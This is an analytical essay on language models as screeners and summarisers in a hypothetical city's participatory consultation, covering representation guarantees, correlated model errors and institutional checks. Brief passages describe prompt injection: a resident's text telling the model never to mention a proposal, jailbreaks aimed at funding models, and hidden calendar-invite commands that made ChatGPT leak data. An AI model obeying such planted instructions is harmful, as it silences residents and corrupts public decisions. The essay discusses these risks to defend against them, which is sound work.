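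Four of the five statements were requests for privacy and user control, and the fifth was that chatbots should stay truthful. This repetition meets the proof's definition of fairness, because 72 of the original participants had raised privacy, control or both. But the five statements contain only about two distinct ideas. The pilot had no comparison list, so the high ratings may partly reflect how much people agree about privacy.

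For a revised version of the paper, Fish and colleagues ran a second pilot in August 2024, on abortion. For comparison, they also gave GPT-4o all the responses and asked it for five representative statements. New participants rated both lists. Of 100 participants, 84 said their statement from the procedure captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and 78 said the same of their statement from the simple request. The average ratings were 5.31 for the procedure and 5.15 for the simple request, on a scale from 0 to 6.

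The researchers also checked whether each list had neglected any group by testing it against the statements on the other list. The largest group with a shared complaint had five members for the procedure's list and nine for GPT-4o's, both well short of the 20 needed for a violation. On a familiar topic with 100 participants, the plain request to GPT-4o did nearly as well as the procedure. The argument for the rule depends on cases where a plain request fails, and this pilot found no such case.

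### Word limits and wrong answers

The original procedure fixes the number of statements but not their length, and its proof fails if the model makes mistakes. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) deals with both problems.

Their version sets a word limit for the whole list, and a statement needs support in proportion to its length. In a 60-word summary for 1,000 residents, a 12-word statement needs 200 supporters, while the six-word "Build a ramp at Mill Lane" needs 100. The software starts at the highest level of agreement, adds any statement with enough supporters at that level, and lowers the level when it finds no more. If the limit were money instead of words, a ramp that costs €60,000 out of €2 million would need 30 supporters out of 1,000. Boehmer and colleagues hope to apply the method to participatory budgeting, but GPT-4o couldn't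 reliably invent projects and estimate their cost.

They allow for four kinds of error.

- β is the most by which a predicted rating can be wrong.
- δ is how far the supporters' ratings of a newly written statement can fall below the level requested.
- γ is the share of the possible supporters that the statement is sure to attract.
- μ is the share of the word limit that the model makes full use of, since GPT-4o tended to write too little.

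The list then satisfies a weaker form of the balanced guarantee. A group must be 1/(γμ) times as large as before to have a claim, and the statement that meets the claim may fall short by up to 2β + δ rating levels. Suppose β and δ are both 1 on a six-level scale, and γ and μ are both 0.8. The request for a ramp now needs 157 supporters instead of 100. If all of them would give it a 6, the guarantee ensures only that at least one of them gets a statement they would rate 3 or higher.

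The error β counts twice because the model can underrate a good statement and overrate a bad one. If β is 1, statements that deserve a 5 and a 3 may both get a 4, and no procedure can distinguish them. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the 2β + δ term.

The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on the size of the errors. In the abortion pilot, predictions on a seven-level scale were wrong by 0.93 levels on average, but β is the largest error. If the model is ever wrong by three levels, 2β is at least 6 and the guarantee no longer rules out any list. In simulations, every list satisfied the exact standard when the answers were perfect. With moderate errors of all four kinds, 45 of 100 lists violated it, and with errors twice as large, all 100 did. These violations were usually much milder than the worst the proof allows.

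Boehmer and colleagues also built a working system, PROSE, with GPT-4o. They tested it on three sets of drug reviews and on comments from 41 participants in the Bowling Green consultation. The table shows the Bowling Green results. A violation means a test statement had enough dissatisfied supporters to deserve a place.

| Method | Average rating (1 to 6) | Test statements that revealed a violation |
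|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.54 | 5% |
| GPT-4o, given the comments | 3.06 | 13% |
| One statement for each cluster of similar people | 2.79 | 37% |
| PROSE with five statements of any length | 2.76 | 22% |
| GPT-4o, given only the topic | 2.54 | 32% |

PROSE also had the highest average and the fewest violations on the drug reviews. But GPT-4o, not the participants, rated all of these lists. The same model wrote the statements, though it rated them with a more elaborate prompt. The test statements also came from PROSE's drafts, so if PROSE never drafted a statement about something like the ramp, the test couldn't show that the list had left it out.

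Boehmer and colleagues explain why the lists repeat themselves. A short statement attracts the most enthusiastic members of a like-minded group, and the software sets them aside. The remaining members are then too few to qualify for the longer statement that would have suited the whole group, so they get another short one, such as the single word "Disappointing" that ended one list of drug reviews.

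### Comparing selection algorithms

Hafid and colleagues compare ways of selecting from opinions people wrote, without using any machine-written statements. Their data come from discussions of the right to protest on Remesh, a platform where participants write opinions and vote on a few written by others. Between 105 and 307 Americans answered each of six questions. Five opinions chosen at random left more than 20% of participants without one they supported on two controversial questions, and fewer than 5% on the other four.

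Some algorithms chose the most popular opinions, those with the most support across political groups (called bridging), or the most varied ones. Others chose opinions that met ordinary or balanced justified representation. Hafid and colleagues added their own rule, which aims for balance and avoids choosing opinions with similar supporters. They measured how many people each list left unrepresented, whether any opinion on it appealed to all political groups, how much of the range of opinion it covered, and how repetitive it was.

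No algorithm was best on every measure. With two or three places on a controversial question, the new rule usually left the fewest people unrepresented, and the other two representation rules also did well. Choosing the most popular opinions was no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse. With more places, the algorithm that selected only for variety could represent more people than the ordinary and balanced rules, though it doesn't guarantee any group representation. On questions where people mostly agreed, the balanced rules covered less of the range of opinion than ordinary justified representation or bridging did when the number of places was moderate or large.

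The finding on popularity is useful for Harbrook because it doesn't depend on fine differences between the rules. The scores for repetition deserve less weight because the setting, as the paper defines it, counts two opinions as near-copies even if up to 80% of participants voted differently on them. Remesh also fills in missing votes with a model's estimates, so most of the votes in the comparison are predictions. Hafid and colleagues repeated the test on complete votes from the Habermas Machine study and got similar results, but those groups had only five members and five opinions each.

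### When the estimates are wrong

In a presentation of PROSE, Boehmer and colleagues say that anyone who trusts the model's answers can trust the whole process. But the proof gives no protection if the answers are biased.

Suppose 240 of 1,000 residents would support the ramp and nothing else on a list of five, but only 20 mentioned it in their comments. The model has to guess the other 220 residents' views from their comments about lamps or parking. If it finds only 150 supporters, the group falls below the 200 needed to claim a place on the list. The software still follows the rule exactly, and anyone who checks the list against the model's estimates will find it fair. The list can therefore leave out a minority view, as the free-form summaries did, even though it comes with a proof of representation and they did not.

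Models tend to make people too alike. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared real people's survey answers with those of personas run on GPT-6 Sol. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of answers 3.7 to 7.6% of the time, while two matching personas did so 46 to 47% of the time. Generative social choice should do better because it uses each person's own words, but when a resident has written only one line, the model has to rely mostly on what similar people usually think. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies representation guarantees for sets of simulated people, but a list that is provably fair to the simulations can still neglect the residents they stand for.

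The procedure limits some kinds of manipulation. The model needs only one resident's text and one statement to predict a rating. If the software keeps each resident's text in a separate prompt, an instruction hidden in one text can distort only that resident's predicted ratings. Writing new statements is riskier, because the model reads many residents' texts together and one of them could contain an instruction never to mention the ramp. Harbrook can reduce this risk by adding the residents' own proposals to the candidates. Boehmer and colleagues note that their proof still holds when the software considers extra statements.

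Fake participants are a different problem, because the rule is designed to give places to groups that agree. A car park company could add 250 invented residents to 1,000 real ones without using hidden instructions or false facts. The invented residents would make up a fifth of the total and have a claim to one of the five places.

### What it would cost to check with real votes

For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend that participants vote on one another's statements as well as on the list, and that the organisers adopt the list only if none of those statements reveals a neglected group. This check uses people's actual votes instead of the model's predictions at the point where errors matter most.

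A full check takes a lot of time. If 1,000 residents each judged Harbrook's 260 proposals and the five statements on the list, spending ten seconds on each, it would take every resident 44 minutes, or over 730 hours in total. Few volunteers would finish. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) points out that on real platforms, each participant judges only a small fraction of the statements.

Choosing which statements each person sees can reduce the number of votes needed. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne et al., 2022) proves that making these choices in advance would require an impractical number of votes. Its method instead shows each new participant the statements that earlier participants liked, and achieves the usual standards of representation even when people vote on only a small fraction of the statements. However, an unusual statement could be shown to fewer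 people if the first few who see it aren't interested.

*Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) reports that a small share of voters can also be enough to find a varied list, even if some of their answers are wrong. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) gives a sampling method for the related task of finding a single statement of common ground, and proves that no other method can do this with fewer questions.

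Checking one suspected omission takes much less work. Harbrook could ask 400 randomly chosen residents about the ramp and the five listed statements, which would take each about a minute, or under seven hours in total. If 24% of residents supported the ramp and nothing on the list, the sample figure would usually fall between 20% and 28%, enough to justify reopening the list. But somebody has to suspect the omission first. To look for omissions nobody suspects, Harbrook could run the same survey on a few proposals drawn at random from everything residents submitted, including the 230 ideas that its eligibility check rejected.

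## Institutional checks, and whether a model should hold the role

A survey can show Harbrook that its list has left out the ramp, but the city also needs rules for putting the ramp back. Parliaments, courts and public agencies have long used such rules on human gatekeepers. Each rule corrects only some failures.

### Ways back onto the ballot

The easiest check is to publish every rejected proposal with the reason for its rejection. If Harbrook publishes its 230 rejections, the wheelchair user can see that the model wrongly assumed that the water authority owns the river bank, and a neighbour who knows that the city owns it can say so. But publication changes nothing unless someone reads the list and someone else has the power to reverse a decision. The reason a model gives may also not be what led to its decision. A reason is easier to check if it includes the number of the rule and the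 words in the proposal that break it.

A right of appeal lets a person reverse the model's decision. It works best when the answer lies outside the text, as with who owns the river bank, because a clerk can phone someone to find out. If a fifth of the rejected proposers appealed and each case took 20 minutes, the appeals would take about 15 hours. But appeals only help people who notice the rejection and feel able to argue. Residents who write in dialect could be rejected because of the model's bias and then not appeal. Harbrook could reduce this risk by letting people appeal with one click and no new argument.

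A signature threshold lets a proposal with enough support, which might be 100 signatures, skip the screening and go straight to the engineers. This protects against a biased or captured gatekeeper even if nobody at the city admits a mistake. But it favours groups that are already organised. The cycling club could get all 15 versions of its lane past the screening, while the wheelchair user would have to find 100 strangers to sign. Allowing each resident to sign only one proposal would help, because 5,000 residents could then get at most 50 proposals to 100 signatures. The city would also have to check that the signatories exist.

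Amendments from the floor deal with bad packages and take-it-or-leave-it offers. A member who wants the ramp without the lamps can propose that. Amendments take time, though, and where majorities cycle, whoever moves the last amendment may gain the power that the agenda setter lost. Voters in an online ballot can't propose amendments from the floor, but Harbrook could give proposers two weeks to withdraw from a merged project and restore their own text.

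The closest evidence for such routes comes from the Danish recruiters, who reduced their software's bias further when they searched beyond its list. Their experience supports giving people access to what the software left out, but it doesn't show which route works best.

### Checking what nobody has complained about

An audit of a random sample of rejections can find mistakes that no proposer has reported. Suppose 43 of Harbrook's 230 rejections are wrong. A random sample of 60 would contain about 11 of them, enough to show that the model has a problem, but it would have only about a one-in-four chance of including the ramp. Most of the wrongly rejected proposals would stay rejected unless the city agrees beforehand to reread every rejection if the error rate is too high.

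Rereading every rejection may be practical. People who screen the abstracts of medical papers get through about 60 to 120 an hour, according to *Human-Comparable Sensitivity of Large Language Models in Identifying Eligible Studies*. At that pace, a clerk could reread all 230 rejections in two to four hours, plus time for any phone calls.

The clerk would miss some mistakes too. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2025), three researchers screened 800 abstracts from 23 medical reviews. Each caught only 72 to 78% of the papers that the original reviewers had included. A clerk with the same record would restore 31 to 33 of the 43 proposals. Mixing some accepted proposals into the pile would keep the clerk from knowing the model's verdicts.

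Summaries need a different check, starting with links from each sentence to the comments behind it. These links expose misstatements and are easy to add if the software records its sources as it writes, though staff should test a few because some will be wrong. To expose omissions, Harbrook also needs to link each comment to its place in the summary or note that it has none. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, call for ways for participants to flag misrepresentation. Links from each comment would show the wheelchair user how the summary treated her comment, so she would know to flag it.

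### Two screeners instead of one

Harbrook could also have two models check each proposal and reject it only if both classify it as ineligible. Suppose each model wrongly rejects 10% of eligible proposals. If their errors are independent, the city will wrongly reject 1% of eligible proposals (0.1 × 0.1). If the models make exactly the same errors, it will still wrongly reject 10% of them.

Real pairs fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the rate of shared errors:

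shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. Gorbett and colleagues apply the formula to false claims that both models accept, but the arithmetic is the same for eligible proposals that both reject. If both error rates are 10%, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

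The rule also admits more ineligible proposals, because a proposal now needs approval from only one of the two models. If each model wrongly accepts 10% of ineligible proposals, two independent models together admit 19%. The table assumes that 432 of Harbrook's 640 ideas are eligible and 208 are not. With a 10% error rate in each direction, one model would then pass about 410, as Harbrook's did.

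| Correlation between the two models' errors | Eligible ideas lost | Ineligible ideas admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as a single model) | 43 | 21 |
| 0.56 | 26 | 29 |
| 0.07 | 7 | 38 |
| 0 (independent) | 4 | 40 |

Letting either of two independent screening models admit an idea would save 39 eligible ideas and admit 19 more ineligible ones. That is worthwhile for an eligibility check, since the engineers can still turn down a bad proposal. Requiring both models to accept would lose 82 eligible ideas and admit only two ineligible ones.

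Under this rule, an attacker has to fool only one of the models to get an ineligible car park on the ballot, but both to get the ramp rejected.

Sanghera and colleagues tested this kind of rule on real screening decisions, using models from 2024. They paired models with each other and with people, and included a paper if either screener accepted it or, in other trials, only if both did. On the 800 abstracts, 66 combinations missed no eligible paper, but at best 46% of the papers they accepted were eligible. On the full set of 119,695 abstracts, the best figure fell to 14.5%. Eligible papers made up a third of the small set but fewer than one in 400 of the full one, so even with a low rate of wrong acceptances, the ineligible papers accepted outnumbered the eligible ones. This would be less of a problem for Harbrook, because most of its ideas are eligible, and more of one for a token-holder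 organisation flooded with spam.

### How far models share their errors

The two middle rows of the table use correlations that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured when models judged which of two chatbot answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The models were therefore much less independent than having three suppliers suggests.

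The correlation of 0.07 is the average for pairs of one leading model and one small, freely downloadable model, but the small models were right only 66% of the time. If these accuracies applied to both kinds of mistake at Harbrook, a leading model paired with a small one would lose 3.6% of eligible proposals and admit 38% of ineligible ones. Two leading models would lose 4.8% and admit 11%. The small model's independence hardly reduces the losses, and its lower accuracy lets in over three times as many ineligible proposals.

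Adding more models has quickly diminishing returns. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ is worth k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 2.2 votes. On the same measure, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual records would have reached about 94%. Better methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

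*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Pairwise correlations had predicted about 2%, so they can understate how often all the models fail together. If every model misjudged the same 5.2% of eligible proposals, Harbrook would lose about 22 of its 432 even if it used all 67 models.

None of these experiments used residents' proposals, so a city has to measure its own rate of shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test that doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. Harbrook could ask each model whether the river bank is public land and, separately, whether it is not. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. In the experiments, such contradictions exposed 30 to 78% of the models' shared errors. The test missed the rest because both models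 were consistent in their wrong answers, just as they would be if they were right.

A person is probably a better second screener than another model, since a clerk can find facts that aren't in the text. But the city would also have to measure how often clerks and models make the same mistakes about proposals.

### Buterin's market and jury

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, would replace the single gatekeeper with a competition. On 13 September 2025 he warned that if a model allocates funding, "people WILL put a jailbreak plus 'gimme all the money'" wherever they can. A jailbreak is text that gets a model to break its rules. Buterin was responding to a demonstration that commands hidden in a calendar invitation could make ChatGPT reveal private data (Richardson, 2025, *Vitalik Buterin Warns Against 'Naive AI Governance,' Pushes for This Market-Driven Alternative*).

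Buterin's alternative, which he calls info finance, is an open market where anyone can contribute a model. Anyone can trigger a spot check, which a human jury evaluates, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls 'AI governance' a "bad idea"*. He argues that this is more robust because several models run at once and rival developers and speculators profit from finding faults quickly.

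A related method is already in trials. In *distilled human judgment reifying ai alignment*, an Ethereum Foundation employee invites people to enter models in two competitions, one to divide funding among open-source projects and one to identify accounts run by bots. The post compares the method to a teacher grading only 100 of 1,000 assignments. In Harbrook, three teams might each enter a model that scores all 260 merged proposals. A jury of residents would set the standard by scoring 26 of them, and the city would use the ranking from the model whose scores came closest to the jury's.

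Sreeram Kannan, the founder of the crypto project EigenLayer, objected that what is worth funding often has no objective answer, even in hindsight, so a market has nothing to settle its bets against. A jury only partly answers this objection. It gives the market a result to settle on, but another jury might have preferred a different model. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* reports Kannan's objection and his prediction that developers would solve jailbreaks fairly quickly. Newer models do resist planted instructions much better, but not completely.

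The evidence on shared errors also weakens the argument from diversity. Hossain and colleagues estimated that the three leading models together were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. If most teams build on the same few models, the market will have little variety even with many entries. The incentive to expose a rival's faults doesn't depend on variety in the same way, so it may be the stronger part of the proposal.

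Buterin has since proposed other uses of AI. He now sees people's limited attention as the weakness of online organisations and calls "AI becomes the government" a dystopian idea (Traders Union, *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*). In February 2026 he suggested that personal models vote as their users would and refer only critical issues to them, while prediction markets filter out spam proposals (Rodrigues, 2026). Both parts would create new gatekeepers. The personal model would select which issues are critical enough to show its user, and a market might filter out the ramp because few traders expect an unfamiliar idea to win.

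### Who picks the cases to check

A jury can correct only the cases it sees. If the city's staff or supplier choose the cases, they can leave out embarrassing ones. If anyone can demand a check, as in Buterin's market, people will demand checks where they already suspect a fault or have money at stake. A company that wants the car park could also challenge 30 rival projects to use up the jury's time.

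Nobody can steer a random draw, but it is unlikely to include any one proposal. With 26 of 260 proposals in the draw, the ramp has a 10% chance of being checked. If the winning model undervalues all 13 proposals about disabled access, the jury would see none of them about one time in four, and usually only one or two, which may be too few to affect which model wins. Drawing a minimum number from each category would help. So would including proposals on which all the models agree, because shared errors never show up as disagreement.

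The draw should also take place in public, after the models' scores are final. Otherwise, a team could learn which 26 proposals the jury will see, tune its model to those, and neglect the rest.

In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider argues that working governments combine predictable rules with people or machines that use discretion, so that the rules can check the discretion. Harbrook could apply this by reserving half of the jury's time for cases drawn at random and half for residents' challenges, limited to one each. These rules would determine which cases the jury hears, and the jurors would use their judgment on each case.

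### Whether accuracy is enough

All these checks aim to make the gatekeeper more accurate. Lazar and Manuali argue that accuracy would not be enough for some democratic functions. If a model could predict Harbrook's vote perfectly, the city could save money by skipping the ballot and still fund the same projects, but it would lose several things that Lazar and Manuali value.

The losers of a majority vote have a reason to accept the result because they can see how they lost, whereas nobody can inspect or reliably reproduce the way a model reached its answer. Taking part in politics also has value in itself, which people give up when a machine takes part for them. And people sometimes change their minds when they face those who disagree, while a prediction treats their preferences as fixed. Lazar and Manuali conclude that procedures for settling competing interests must be "fair, simple, secure,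 transparent and contestable", and they doubt that language models will ever meet that standard.

They are more open to models that summarise consultations, if the models are held to higher standards than people. People can answer for their errors, and their different biases tend to cancel out, while one model can repeat the same bias in thousands of consultations. Kohli's finding that human judges are more independent than models supports the point about biases. But biases can cancel out only when there are many readers, so a city with one clerk doesn't get this benefit.

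Harbrook's process has stages on both sides of this line. Sorting comments into themes is information processing, which Lazar and Manuali could accept. Cutting 260 proposals to 60 settles competing claims, even though nobody calls it a vote, so by their criteria it should follow a rule that residents can check, such as a count of supporters. The eligibility check falls in between. It is a factual question whether the river bank is public land, but a rule that projects must "benefit the community" would require the model to make a political judgment.

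Enríquez and colleagues argue that the present system offers either serious discussion for a few people or superficial participation for many. Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, and public hearings favour people with time and confidence over shift workers and those who don't speak the main language well. Models can translate, simplify and organise contributions at little extra cost per person. They would rather have models find agreement among statements people have written than have them write the consensus, which would favour a Polis-style process over the Habermas Machine.

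The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Enríquez and colleagues cite Lazar and Manuali with approval and also want to keep models away from formal decisions. They still disagree about how much good AI-assisted discussion can do. Lazar and Manuali think the main obstacle is that few people want to spend hours deliberating, and they suspect that the experiments went well because participants had little at stake. Enríquez and colleagues reply that in-person meetings can't include whole populations and that well-designed online discussions can achieve comparable results. They accept that the tools have worked in carefully designed settings but have not yet proved reliable across real deployments.

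The arm's-length principle is hard to apply when officials read only the summary, because the model then controls which residents' points they can consider.

### Compared with tired staff and unread submissions

Human analysis of consultations has serious faults too. Lazar and Manuali acknowledge that civil servants' analysis probably loses information and introduces bias, because people can't reliably process so much text. Enríquez and colleagues add that agencies struggle to find the useful points among masses of duplicates. How much this favours a model depends on the number of submissions.

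At 60 to 120 texts an hour, one person could read all 640 of Harbrook's ideas in 5 to 11 hours, so the city can't defend automatic rejection by claiming that the ideas would otherwise go unread. The bottleneck is the engineers' time, and ranking the ideas with a model doesn't give them more of it. Harbrook could give most of the engineers' 60 places to the ideas with the most support from residents and fill the rest at random, which would give little-known ideas a chance.

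In a consultation with 100,000 responses, however, reading them all once would take 830 to 1,670 hours. If staff had time to read only a random 5,000, they would miss a point that 20 people raised 36% of the time and a point that one person raised 95% of the time. A model that reads everything is an improvement if it misses such points less often. The city could find out by having staff read a random 1,000 responses, which would take 8 to 17 hours, and check them against the model's summary.
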